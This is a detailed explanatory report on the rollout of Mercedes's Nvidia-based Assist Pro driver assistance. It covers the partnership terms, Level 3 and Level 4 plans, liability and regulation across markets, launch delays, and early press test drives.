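Business Quarter's *Wayve secures Mercedes autonomous driving production deal* (2026) reports that the agreement followed several years of technical work between the two companies. Mercedes had also invested in Wayve in February 2026, in a $1.2 billion funding round that valued the company at $8.6 billion. Nvidia invested in the same round, according to CleanTechnica's *Wayve Attracts Fresh Investments From NVIDIA, Microsoft, Uber, & Mercedes* (2026). So Nvidia owns part of a company whose driving software competes with Nvidia's own for Mercedes's business. Nvidia's main business is chips, though, and Wu says carmakers are free to run other companies' software on them. If Mercedes uses Wayve's software on an Nvidia computer, Nvidia loses its share of the subscription but still sells the hardware.

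### How dependent is Mercedes on Nvidia?

Mercedes depends heavily on Nvidia for the cars it sells now, and less for those it has yet to design. A CLA on an American road contains Nvidia's chip and software written for that chip. To replace the software, Mercedes would have to adapt another company's software to the same cameras and radars, test it again and possibly seek new approvals. Momenta's quick preparation for the American test drive shows that a good demonstration doesn't take long, but building a system that thousands of untrained owners can use takes far more work.

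Long support matters for the same reason. Wu told The Verge that Nvidia commits to supporting each generation of its car technology for 10 to 15 years, which Wu called "almost insane" by Silicon Valley standards. Nvidia's priorities, which Mercedes does not control, may change well before then. Wu says the company moved its focus from Level 2 to Level 4 about a year and a half before the 42HOW interview, although it still works on Level 2. KrASIA puts cars at less than 2% of Nvidia's annual revenue, and Wu negotiates with colleagues almost every week over how many of Nvidia's own processors the car team may use for training and testing.

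But Mercedes has some bargaining power too. Under the terms Wu described, Nvidia gets its share only when Mercedes sells a package, and Wayve gives Mercedes a Western alternative if the next negotiation goes badly. Having several suppliers is expensive, though, because Mercedes must integrate and test each system separately. Improvements that Nvidia makes to the CLA also won't reach cars that run Wayve's software.

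Nvidia reaches the driver only through Mercedes. The owner pays Mercedes for Assist Pro in its store and sees Mercedes's name on the screen. Besides money, Nvidia gets experience and data from the partnership. Wu says Nvidia gathers driving data through its projects with different carmakers and trains its models on all of it. Mercedes benefits from other companies' recordings, but its own may help Nvidia build a better system for a competitor.

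### The S-Class and Level 4

The next joint project is a Level 4 version of the S-Class that could carry passengers without a driver. Mercedes-Benz's *Future robotaxi ecosystem* (2026), published on 29 January, says the car has backups for steering, braking, computing and power. In a Level 2 car such as the CLA, the driver can provide much of this backup, for example by continuing to steer if the power steering fails. A robotaxi has to reach a safe place by itself.

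Mercedes has arranged two robotaxi projects for the S-Class, with different software:

- Nvidia provides its Hyperion hardware design and a Level 4 version of DRIVE AV, and Uber offers the rides. Nvidia and Uber plan to start their wider robotaxi service in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027 and to reach 28 cities by 2028, according to 42HOW. They haven't said that the S-Class will be among the first cars.
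- Momenta provides the software for a second service, which Lumo, a subsidiary of the technology company K2, plans to run first in Abu Dhabi. Just Auto reported that road tests there would begin before the end of 2026.

If both schedules hold, the first S-Class robotaxis on the road will run on Momenta's software. Mercedes is thus spreading its risk at Level 4 too, even though its chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, called Nvidia its "most important strategic partner in automated driving" when the two companies extended their partnership on 16 October 2026 (Zurvas, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*).

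The October agreement covers better driver assistance as well as Level 4 cars, including chauffeur-style "robolimousines". Mercedes contributes MB.OS and the vehicles, and Nvidia contributes Hyperion, the Alpamayo Stack and Halos. The companies named no models. They also gave no launch date or financial terms (Nordqvist, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*), so it isn't known whether the revenue share will continue. The stated aim is safe, highly automated driving "in the next decade", which could mean within ten years or not until the 2030s. Wu was more definite in April, saying that Nvidia hoped to achieve commercial autonomous driving by 2028, according to 42HOW.

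Level 4 also needs much more hardware than the CLA has. The published figures for Nvidia's design don't quite agree.

| | CLA with Assist Pro | Nvidia's Level 4 design, according to Wu | Nvidia's Level 3 and 4 design, according to Counterpoint Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Radars | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Lidars | None | 3 | 1 |
| Computer | One Orin | Thor, with a backup computer | Two Thor computers |

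Wu was speaking from memory, and Nvidia may have changed the design between the two accounts. In both accounts, a second computer can take over if the first fails. Wu thinks Thor is "probably sufficient" for Level 4 but is less sure that it can process 30 images a second. Nvidia is planning a more powerful successor.

The newer computer also matters for Level 2 cars. Wu told The Verge that Nvidia's next model will reason partly in language, and that drivers will be able to ask it what it is doing or tell it to change lanes. The computer in current vehicles is too limited for this model, so Nvidia will put it in the next generation, and owners of today's CLA will probably never get it.

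## Who is responsible when the system drives, and which rules decide where it can be sold?

A driver who uses Assist Pro, a Level 2 system, remains responsible for driving the car. Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system that Mercedes dropped from its revised models in 2026, let the driver look away in slow motorway traffic, which shifted part of the responsibility for a crash to Mercedes. In the US, a carmaker can sell a Level 2 system without asking a regulator first, but in Europe an authority has to approve it.

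### One collision at two levels

Suppose a Mercedes is travelling at 30 mph in a traffic jam on a California freeway while its assistance system steers and brakes. The driver is reading a magazine. A motorcyclist ahead stops, the system fails to brake, and the car hits and injures the motorcyclist.

The driver should have been watching the road if the system was Hands-Free Highway Assist (Level 2), but was free to read if it was Drive Pilot (Level 3), because the car never issued a takeover request.

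Under criminal law, a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person broke a duty, such as the duty to drive with care. At Level 2, reading a magazine at the wheel is good evidence of a breach. At Level 3, the prosecutor would need other evidence, such as proof that the driver had ignored an earlier request to take over. Prosecutors could in principle charge an engineer or a manager, but they would have to trace the failure to that person's conduct, which is difficult when hundreds of people have worked on the software.

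Civil law decides who compensates the motorcyclist. At Level 2, the motorcyclist would normally claim against the driver, and the driver's insurer would pay. At Level 3, a claim against a Californian driver who had followed the rules would be weak, so the motorcyclist would have more reason to pursue Mercedes. In Germany the level matters less to the motorcyclist, because the keeper of a car is generally liable for the harm it causes, even when not at fault. The keeper's insurer pays and may then try to recover the money from Mercedes.

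Product liability covers defects, including poor design and inadequate warnings, and it applies at both Level 2 and Level 3. The driver's inattention doesn't automatically clear the manufacturer. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, a Level 2 system, although the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. A claim against the manufacturer is stronger at Level 3, because the car failed at a task the manufacturer designed it to perform alone. The EU's revised product liability rules explicitly cover software and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

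Short descriptions of responsibility therefore tend to assign all of it to one party. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, quotes the group's automation specialist, Frank Mütze, as saying that a driver using assistance remains "100% legally responsible". The driver does keep the duty to drive, but the manufacturer may still have to pay part of the damages. *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report from 快科技, says Mercedes took full responsibility for accidents that happened while Drive Pilot was on. But a driver who ignored a request to take over, or another road user, could also be at fault.

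### Drive Pilot

In 2021 most carmakers were staying at Level 2, where the legal risks "remain squarely with the driver" (Fortune, 2021). Honda already had a Level 3 car in Japan, the Legend, and BMW had just withdrawn a pledge to offer Level 3 in its iX electric SUV. Mercedes went ahead with Level 3, and at the end of that year it received what its *Automated driving in Germany* (2025) describes as the first internationally valid type approval for such a system.

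Drive Pilot went on sale in Germany in May 2022. It worked only on motorways, and its top speed was 60 km/h until the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's motor transport authority, raised the limit to 95 km/h, according to heise online's *Mercedes is allowed to drive up to 95 km/h (Level 3)*. Even 95 km/h is well below normal speeds on a clear autobahn.

In the US, Mercedes needed permission from each state. Nevada was the first to give it, in January 2023, because the car met the state's law on autonomous vehicles. Slashdot's *Mercedes Is the First Certified Level-3-Autonomy Car Company In the US* describes this partly as a certification by SAE, but SAE only defines the levels of automation.

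California followed on 8 June 2023, making Mercedes the fourth company with a permit to deploy autonomous vehicles there and the first that could sell or lease them to the public. The state's motor vehicle department limited Drive Pilot to daylight, speeds of up to 40 mph, and highways in five parts of the state, plus Interstate 15 towards Nevada (California DMV, 2023). The permit excluded city streets, roadworks, heavy rain and heavy fog. Mercedes had to certify that it had tested the system and was satisfied it was safe, and to show that it had $5 million of insurance or a bond. Owners had to watch a video before Mercedes would activate the function. According to ArenaEV, the system also needed a car in front to follow.

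Drive Pilot was also expensive to build. Its equipment included lidar, a rear-window camera, microphones to detect emergency vehicles and a sensor for wet roads (Mercedes-Benz, 2023). The car also had a detailed road map, precise positioning, and backups for its steering, brakes and electrical supply.

US customers paid $2,500 a year for Drive Pilot. A commuter who used it in suitable traffic jams for 20 minutes on each of 230 working days would get about 77 hours of use, at roughly $33 an hour. At five minutes a day, it would cost about $130 an hour. Over three years, Assist Pro would cost about half as much as Drive Pilot at the announced price. Assist Pro also works on far more roads, but Drive Pilot let the driver do something else while it drove.

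Sales in California started slowly. Jones (2024), in *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S*, found through a public records request that 65 cars with the system were available there on 11 April 2024, about four months after US sales began. One had been sold by the time the article was updated. Mercedes would not confirm sales figures, and the records didn't cover Nevada or later months. Jones also reports that a three-year package cost €5,000 to €7,000 in Europe.

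In January 2026 Mercedes paused its Drive Pilot programme, according to Slashdot's *Mercedes Temporarily Scraps Its Level 3 'Eyes-off' Driving Feature*. The revised S-Class and EQS, the only two models that had offered Drive Pilot, arrived without it.

### Why Mercedes went back to Level 2

In November 2026 Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, told journalists that being first with a technology does not mean meeting customers' needs, 快科技 reports. Mercedes says it came to "regret" rushing Level 3, according to Bierenkoven. The low sales and narrow limits make this explanation credible, since a system that works only in slow traffic offers little to someone with a long drive on an open motorway.

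Mercedes gave WardsAuto a second reason, the difficulty of getting Level 3 certified state by state, which is also plausible because Drive Pilot never got beyond California and Nevada. Other reports cite a hardware problem, Mercedes' loss of a lidar supply deal with the American company Luminar. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* says the programme brought diminishing returns without this sensor. The weak sales were probably the more basic problem, since stronger demand might have justified finding another supplier.

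Other carmakers face these difficulties too. S&P Global Mobility (2026), a market research company, says Level 3 systems have narrower operating limits, greater legal exposure and more complex testing than advanced Level 2 systems. It expects cheaper sensors and better computers to make future Level 3 programmes more viable, though it still expects them to spread more slowly.

Mercedes's plans for Level 3 changed during 2026. The company had told WardsAuto that it was working on a version for speeds of up to 81 mph. By November, Burzer intended to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with production cars after 2030. Jones reported in 2024 that Burzer's predecessor, Markus Schäfer, expected Level 4 to be available to consumers by 2030.

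The CLA would probably need more than backup systems for steering, braking and power to reach Level 3, although WardsAuto reported that these would be the main additions to Assist Pro's hardware. In 2023 Mercedes called lidar and the other additional sensors "indispensable" for safe Level 3 driving, and the CLA has no lidar. A software update alone is therefore unlikely to let CLA drivers look away from the road.

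Critics object that Mercedes now sells a system that does more of the driving but leaves the driver with more of the responsibility. ETSC argues that people become less attentive as assistance improves, and that they are bad at watching a machine for long periods and then taking over in a split second. A camera can check whether drivers are looking at the road, but not whether they are thinking about it. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, also warns that people can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving.

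This is a serious objection to Assist Pro but a weaker argument for keeping Drive Pilot. Drive Pilot never worked on city streets, and a Level 3 system that did would have to handle pedestrians and junctions without a driver watching. For most city trips in the next few years, the alternative to Assist Pro is therefore ordinary driving. The criticism is stronger for motorway traffic jams, where Mercedes had a system for which it accepted more responsibility and chose to replace it with one for which it accepts less.

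### US rules

Under US law, a carmaker certifies that a new model meets federal safety standards and does not have to get it approved. None of those standards specifies how well a Level 2 system must drive in a city. Mercedes was therefore not waiting for federal approval when it missed its original US launch date. California's deployment permits apply only to Levels 3 to 5, so Assist Pro doesn't need one.

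Regulators can still act after a car is on sale. NHTSA treats a driving assistance system as vehicle equipment, so the manufacturer must recall it if it has a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. NHTSA can open an investigation based on complaints or incidents that did not end in a crash.

Crash reports help it find such defects. The current reporting order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company covered by the order has five days after learning of a Level 2 crash on a public road to report it if both of these conditions apply:

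- The system was on, or the driver tried to turn it on, at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it.
- Somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash on the grounds that the system switched off just before the impact. A company also can't delay its report until it has confirmed the facts, because a customer complaint or a news report counts as notice. If it fails to report, it risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

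The order is stricter for Level 3 and above. When a car hits an empty parked vehicle and needs a tow truck, but no airbag goes off and nobody is hurt, the manufacturer must report the crash within five days if Drive Pilot was on but doesn't have to report it if Assist Pro was on. Public data on Assist Pro will therefore leave out many minor collisions.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to keep three details confidential: the name or version of the system, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. So an outsider may learn that a CLA crashed with a Level 2 system on, but not whether it was Assist Pro or basic Assist. The order was issued on 24 April 2025 and lasts three years. If Mercedes launches in the first half of 2027, the order will cover roughly the first year of general sales unless NHTSA renews it.

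California's vehicle code bars manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. A Californian dealer who repeated Huang's phrase "the first AV car from Nvidia" in an advertisement could break this law. California's DMV has accused Tesla of false advertising over its driving assistance. Manufacturers and dealers must also give buyers a clear notice of what a Level 2 feature does and what its limits are, including when they add it through a software update, which is how many owners will get Assist Pro.

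### European rules

In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The main rules for Level 2 systems are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which came into force on 22 September 2024. Its term for them is driver control assistance systems (DCAS). The driver remains responsible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE*. Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a carmaker does not have to repeat the whole process in each one.

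The UN has been extending the regulation in stages, in packages of changes that it calls "series of amendments".

| Version | What it adds | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Common approval rules for supervised steering and speed control | 22 September 2024 |
| 01 series | Manoeuvres that the system starts itself; driving without a request to hold the wheel | 26 September 2025 |
| 02 series | System-started manoeuvres away from highways; stricter driver monitoring and reporting | Adopted in June 2026; probably early 2027 |
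| Proposed supplement to the 01 series | Hands-off driving on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h | Vote planned for November 2026; mid-2027 at the earliest if adopted |

The 01 series of amendments to UN R171 allowed hands-off motorway systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes the two additions in the series. BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany to have a hands-off system approved under the regulation, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025).

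Assist Pro depends more on the 02 series, because it starts turns and lane changes in cities without asking the driver to confirm each one. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists these "system-initiated manoeuvres" away from highways among the changes. ETSC says drivers may take both hands off the wheel only on motorways. In Europe, these rules would therefore require hands-on city driving, though Mercedes has presented it as its own safety decision.

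GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) confirms that the UN committee adopted the 02 series in June. Countries have six months from the formal notification to object. For the 01 series, the UN sent the notification on 26 March 2025, nobody objected, and the changes became binding on 26 September (United Nations, 2025). On the same timetable, the 02 series should take effect around January 2027.

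The proposed supplement would extend hands-off driving to roads that resemble motorways but are not officially motorways. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these roads must have at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between the two directions, and no level crossings or junctions. The 130 km/h cap is slightly below the 137 km/h that Mercedes plans to allow in the US.

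Some governments have doubts about the pace of these changes. At a UN meeting in January 2026, Norway's representative warned that more hands-off driving and more system-started manoeuvres could bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the task force answered that each stage adds new uses rather than correcting safety problems in the previous one. That explains the frequent amendments but isn't evidence that the earlier versions are safe.

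ETSC is partly right to complain that Europe is "driving blind" because it has no central agency that, like NHTSA, collects and investigates these crashes. The 02 series requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events to the authority that approved the system, so regulators will receive some information. But reports to separate national authorities are harder for outsiders to compare than a single public database.

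### What Germany can allow earlier

The KBA can grant permits for tests that go beyond normal approvals, according to the German parliament's research service (Bundestag (2026)). A test permit lets a company try its system on public roads, but not sell it. EU law has an exemption that can allow sales of new technology. While the European Commission decides whether to authorise the exemption, a national authority can give a provisional approval that applies only in its own country.

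Mercedes may have been counting on this exemption. In May 2026, it announced in *Point-to-point navigation* (2026) that it would start in selected German cities by the end of the year, probably before the 02 series takes effect. The announcement did not mention the legal route. In *Mercedes targets year-end Germany rollout for urban assisted driving* (2026), Reuters described a race with BMW and Tesla, which would have been a reason not to wait for the UN. Mercedes now plans to start in the first half of 2027, which fits the UN timetable better but does not prove that the rules caused the delay.

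German law already allows Level 3 cars, and Level 4 cars in areas the authorities have approved individually. On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers will need audited safety management, rigorous tests, continuous monitoring and data recording. The UN rules matter for the driverless S-Class but don't change what a CLA owner may do.

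### Chinese rules and a comparison by market

China does not apply the UN regulation. Its industry ministry, MIIT, must approve a vehicle model before it can be sold, and under a February 2025 notice manufacturers must also file software updates with the ministry before sending them to cars. The ministry has told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as autonomous driving.

China is also preparing a compulsory national standard for Level 2 systems, including those that follow a navigation route through a city. A September 2025 draft would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, with a planned start date of 1 January 2027. China's representative said at the UN meeting in January 2026 that work on the standard was continuing. Mercedes launched Assist Pro in China in late 2025, before the standard was final.

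| Market and level | What needs approval | Who decides | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Level 2 | Nothing before sale; the manufacturer certifies the car | Manufacturer; NHTSA can act on defects afterwards | Long-standing federal law; current crash-reporting order since 16 June 2025 |
| California, Level 3 | Use of the system on specified roads | California DMV | Drive Pilot permit issued 8 June 2023 |
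| Nevada, Level 3 | Compliance with the state's autonomous vehicle law | State of Nevada | Drive Pilot accepted in January 2023 |
| Germany, Level 2 | The vehicle type and its assistance system | KBA, or another country's authority whose approval Germany recognises | UN Regulation 171 since 22 September 2024; wider city functions probably from early 2027 |
| Germany, Level 3 | The vehicle type and its automated system | KBA | Drive Pilot approved at the end of 2021 |
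| China, Level 2 | The vehicle model; manufacturers also file software updates | MIIT | Update notice since February 2025; new standard planned for 1 January 2027 |

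## How did the rollout compare with what was promised?

Huang said the system would reach American drivers in the first quarter of 2026. Mercedes now plans to put Assist Pro on general sale in the first half of 2027, nine to 15 months after that quarter ended. Mercedes's own promise in January was vaguer, and the company will miss it by at most six months if the current plan holds.

### Four dates for one launch

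At CES on 5 January 2026, Huang said the car would be on the road in the US in the first quarter, in Europe in the second and in Asia later in the year. Mercedes announced Assist Pro the same day but promised only to launch it in the US "later this year", according to Claims Journal's *Mercedes to Offer Autonomous Driving Tech for US City Streets* (2026). Gizmodo's report from the show gave a third date for Assist Pro's arrival in new cars, "starting this spring".

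The fourth comes from Nvidia's article about the CLA. In the version online in August 2026, Nvidia wrote that it expected to bring the software to US roads "by end of this year". Nvidia may have edited the article after CES, so Mercedes's statement is better evidence that the spoken and written dates differed from the start.

| Who gave the date | US | Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, on stage | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Later in 2026 |
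| Mercedes | Later in 2026 | After the US | Already on sale in China |
| Gizmodo, reporting from CES | Spring 2026 | No date | No date |
| Nvidia, in writing (August version) | By the end of 2026 | No date | No date |

These dates are technically compatible, since a launch in March would also have been "later this year". But a company that expects to launch within 12 weeks would normally say so. Mercedes was also more likely to know the launch date, because it sells the system.

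Huang may have been talking about the car rather than the city driving function. American buyers could order the electric CLA early in 2026, so on that reading he roughly kept the promise. But he also showed the audience a video of the car navigating San Francisco, and few people watching would have guessed that the version on sale that quarter would offer only basic Assist.

### From January to December 2026

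Mercedes first sold Assist Pro in China, starting in late 2025, before Huang promised a date for Asia. The Chinese version uses Momenta's software, so it can't count as an early delivery of Nvidia's. Mercedes's November announcement covers only Germany and the US, and gives no date for the rest of Asia.

In the US, the first quarter ended with basic Assist still the most that a CLA buyer could get.

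On 22 May, with less than six weeks of the second quarter left, Mercedes-Benz changed the European date, announcing that point-to-point driving would be available in selected German cities by the end of 2026 and nationwide by early 2027. A company spokesperson told Reuters that Stuttgart and Munich would be first.

Mercedes demonstrated the system in Berlin in October and formally introduced the German version on 21 October, as *Mercedes-Benz Introduces MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO To Make City Driving Easier From 2027* (2026) reports. The plan was now narrower. According to Hesse's *Mercedes-Benz bringt Point-to-Point-Fahrassistenz nach Deutschland* (2026), selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich who already had suitable cars would get the function at the end of the year, and general sale would start in the first half of 2027.

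The cities and the year-end target were the same as in May, but far fewer people would be able to take part. Anyone who read in May that the function would be "available" in Munich could reasonably have expected to buy it there by the end of the year. The target for general sale changed from "early 2027" to the first half of 2027, which could be a delay of several months or no delay, depending on what Mercedes meant by "early".

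On 16 November Mercedes gave dates for both countries together. Four days later it announced that the KBA, Germany's motor transport authority, had approved Assist Pro. Mercedes is the first manufacturer to get KBA approval for point-to-point assistance, according to *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026).

Early access is due to begin in December in California, Stuttgart and Munich. As of 6 December, nobody appears to have reported that it has started in any of them. It isn't late yet, because Mercedes has promised only the month. The first participants could receive the software some time before journalists hear about it.

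If Californians do get the function this month, Nvidia will be able to say that its city driving software reached US roads in 2026, which would match the words "to U.S. roads" in its article. But the participants are a selected group in one state, so the release would be a poor match for the "production launch" promised in the article's subtitle. It would also fall short of what Mercedes told the public in January, when it gave a price and offered subscriptions to any buyer.

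### The car, the hardware and the function

Much of the confusion about the launch comes from treating three separate events as one:

- Mercedes puts the car on sale. For the electric CLA in the US, this has happened.
- The factory fits the cameras, radars and computer that Assist Pro needs. This can vary between two cars of the same model.
- Mercedes switches the function on, through a software update. For the American public, this has not happened.

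In January CleanTechnica wrote that Mercedes "has launched" the technology in the United States, when Mercedes had only announced it. On 16 November Rivers reported on the new functions under a headline that included "Now Available", although the article gives the date as early 2027.

Mercedes added to the confusion. In its May statement, it wrote that Germany would get the technology "alongside China and the United States", which sounds as if American owners already had it. Five months later, Hesse reported that Mercedes was calling the German launch a national first, after comparable systems had gone on sale in China and the US. Mercedes was not selling such a system in the US at the time, although Tesla was.

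A dealer who says that a CLA "has" Assist Pro may mean only that the car could run it one day. A buyer can ask whether the function works in that car now and, if not, whether the car has all the hardware it needs.

### When will American owners get it?

The November coverage contains three dates for the US. Bierenkoven and DeMattia give spring 2027 for the country outside California. Mercedes-Benz gives the first half of 2027 on its product page. Other reports mention a nationwide launch sometime in 2027.

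Most of the conflict disappears once Assist Pro and hands-free highway driving are considered separately. BÖRSE ONLINE, a German investment magazine, carried a news agency report on Mercedes's release of 16 November. According to that report, point-to-point driving will be available in both countries in the first half of 2027, and hands-free highway driving will come to the US during the year. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) summarises the release in the same way and adds that the hands-free function will launch nationwide in the US.

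Spring falls within the first half of the year, so it is probably a more exact target from Mercedes's American business. DeMattia quotes Jason Hoff, the chief executive of that business, which suggests that US journalists worked from an American version of the announcement. That version seems to apply the spring date to both functions. Hands-Free Highway Assist works only on approved roads, so Mercedes could start selling it in spring and still need the rest of the year to cover the whole country.

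The best estimate for when American owners outside California will get Assist Pro is therefore spring 2027, and a release as late as 30 June would still fit the plan. Hands-Free Highway Assist could arrive at the same time or up to six months later.

Germany gets the two functions in the opposite order. Mercedes planned to introduce hands-free motorway driving there by the end of 2026, ahead of Assist Pro. The Californian early access programme includes both functions, while the German one covers only Assist Pro, probably because German customers shouldn't need early access to a function that is about to go on sale.

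### Which cars qualify?

Bierenkoven and DeMattia both say the Californian programme covers the electric CLA from model years 2026 and 2027, the electric GLC from 2027, the S-Class, the GLS, and the GLE SUV and coupe.

Bierenkoven writes that Mercedes will choose participants from owners and lessees, but DeMattia mentions only lessees, so it is unclear whether people who bought the car outright are eligible. Mercedes does not appear to have published how many people it will admit or how it will choose them.

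Owners of these models also need the right equipment in their cars. The US programme starts in California, so owners in other states cannot join yet. The German programme is open only to selected customers in two cities, and in October Mercedes had not yet named the eligible models.

The general launch will be wider. Mercedes plans to offer Assist Pro with every type of drivetrain, which should include the CLA hybrid, and to extend it gradually across its cars and vans. It has promised to announce models and prices before each launch. Because the extension will be gradual, some models may not qualify by 30 June 2027, even if the general launch takes place in the first half of that year.

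Salisbury, DeMattia and Ashby report that existing owners will be able to buy the function if their car has the necessary hardware. Ashby adds that these over-the-air purchases will begin only after the full market launch. German buyers will get a free trial month after the launch, according to Hesse, but it is not clear whether Americans will get one too.

Mercedes has said less about its plans for other countries and gave none for the UK. The KBA approved Assist Pro under UN Regulation 171. Mercedes says the regulation could let it offer the system in other markets that apply the same rules, but it has not named any.

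### Why did the dates move?

Neither company appears to have explained the American delay. Mercedes links the German launch to the international rules, which it expects to take effect in January 2027, but it has not blamed them for a delay. It has described its work with the authorities as a way of reaching the road "quickly and responsibly". The explanations below are therefore inferences.

Regulation is a good explanation for the delay in Europe. The UN did not adopt the rules that Assist Pro needs for city driving until June 2026, the last month of the quarter Huang had promised. Mercedes would have needed a special exemption to meet that date, so it was unrealistic when Huang gave it, however good the software was.

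The KBA's November decision is harder to reconcile with this timetable, because it came before the new rules were due to take effect. The KBA may have tested the car against the text the UN had already adopted, or given a provisional approval that applies only in Germany. Either would help explain how Mercedes can plan a customer trial in December. Since the approval has been granted and the rules are due in January, regulation can explain little of any further delay beyond the first weeks of 2027.

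In the US, where Level 2 systems need no prior approval, the rollout most likely missed the first quarter because the software wasn't ready for ordinary customers. When Edmunds tried Assist Pro, its reviewer had to sit in the passenger seat beside a member of the development team, because the system was "still months away from release". In November Bierenkoven sat behind the wheel, with a Mercedes engineer in the passenger seat.

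That suggests growing confidence but doesn't prove it. Carmakers may have insurance or legal reasons not to let journalists drive a prototype, and a demonstration is more likely to go well with a company driver. Still, it would be odd to forbid a journalist to drive a system that thousands of customers were supposed to be using within weeks.

Testing probably took time too, and the early access programme suggests that Mercedes wants to do more of it. December to spring is roughly three to six months, and Mercedes officials have spoken of updates every three months, so the company could collect reports from its first customers and release one or two new versions before general sale. An engineer's test route cannot show how people behave after weeks with the system, when they have stopped watching it so closely. But a limited release also creates publicity, and some carmakers would run one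 even if they considered the software finished.

The number of models also grew during the year. In January Gizmodo described Assist Pro as an option on the electric CLA. WardsAuto reported that it would launch across the US in both the CLA and the revised S-Class. By November the Californian programme covered five model lines. Engineers have to tune and test the system for each vehicle. A GLS, for example, is taller and heavier than a CLA, so its cameras are at a different height and it needs a different braking force to stop.

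This explains the delay only if Mercedes decided to launch several models together. Otherwise, it could have started with the CLA in the spring and added the rest later, as it seemed to be planning in January. It may have preferred a larger launch that also included hands-free highway driving, which GM and Ford already offered. A purely commercial reason for waiting is less convincing, though, because neither company earns anything from American sales of Assist Pro until those sales begin. Nvidia had a particular interest in an early start because of its revenue share.

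On this evidence, the rules are the main reason for the German delay, and unfinished software and testing are the most likely reasons for the American one. The wider choice of models probably added to both delays. Internal test results or a dated release plan would settle the question, but neither company appears to have published any.

### Promised and actual dates by market

The delays in the table run from the end of the promised period to the start and end of the period Mercedes now gives.

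| Market and function | Promise | Position on 6 December 2026 | Current plan | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Assist Pro | First quarter of 2026 (Huang, January) | Not on general sale | First half of 2027 | 9 to 15 months |
| US, Assist Pro | Later in 2026 (Mercedes, January) | Not on general sale | First half of 2027 | Up to 6 months |
| California, early access to both functions | December 2026 (Mercedes, November) | No report that it has begun | December 2026 | None so far |
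| US, Hands-Free Highway Assist | During 2027 (Mercedes, November) | Not on general sale | During 2027 | None so far |
| Germany, Assist Pro | Second quarter of 2026 for Europe (Huang, January) | KBA approval announced on 20 November; not on general sale | First half of 2027 | 6 to 12 months |
| Germany, Assist Pro | Selected cities by the end of 2026, nationwide by early 2027 (Mercedes, May) | Early access due in Stuttgart and Munich; no report that it has begun | Early access in December 2026; general sale in the first half of 2027 | General sale possibly a few months later |
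| Rest of Europe, Assist Pro | Second quarter of 2026 (Huang, January) | Not on sale | No date announced | At least 5 months so far |
| China, Assist Pro with Momenta's software | Not part of Nvidia's promise | On sale since late 2025 | Already launched | None |
| Asia, Nvidia's version | Later in 2026 (Huang, January) | No launch announced | No date announced | Less than a month left to meet the promise |

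## How well does it drive in the tests so far?

Most journalists who tried Assist Pro were impressed. On trips of 20 to 50 minutes through San Francisco, it handled most situations by itself, and the person at the wheel stepped in a few times at most. No account mentions a crash. But the companies organised these drives and usually chose the route. The drives also total only a few hours, too little to show how often the system makes a serious mistake.

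### San Francisco, December 2025

Gizmodo reports that Mercedes held a media day in San Francisco in December 2025 with a pre-release electric CLA. Other journalists described similar rides there, mostly without giving a date. They sat in the passenger seat, usually with a Mercedes employee driving. The table includes the Ars Technica article *Hands off! An on-the-road demo of Mercedes’ advanced new driver assist* and an account from Sidewalk Hustle, a small website. The Sidewalk Hustle account is the least reliable because it wrongly describes the car as having lidar.

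| Account | Length | Person at the wheel | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | 20 minutes | Mercedes representative | None described |
| *Hands off! An on-the-road demo of Mercedes’ advanced new driver assist* | 20 minutes | Not the journalist | None |
| SlashGear | About 40 minutes | Professional test driver | Braked just after the car did, for a pedestrian |
| J.D. Power | 30 minutes | Mercedes engineer | A few, to give pedestrians more room |
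| Edmunds | About 50 minutes | Member of the development team | One, for a car that cut in |
| heise online | 45 minutes | Not stated | Not stated; three situations handled imperfectly |
| George | "Short loop" | Lucas Bolster of Mercedes | None described |
| Baldwin | Not stated | Christoph von Hugo or Bolster (the article names both) | None |
| Sidewalk Hustle | Over 30 minutes | Mercedes employee | None described |

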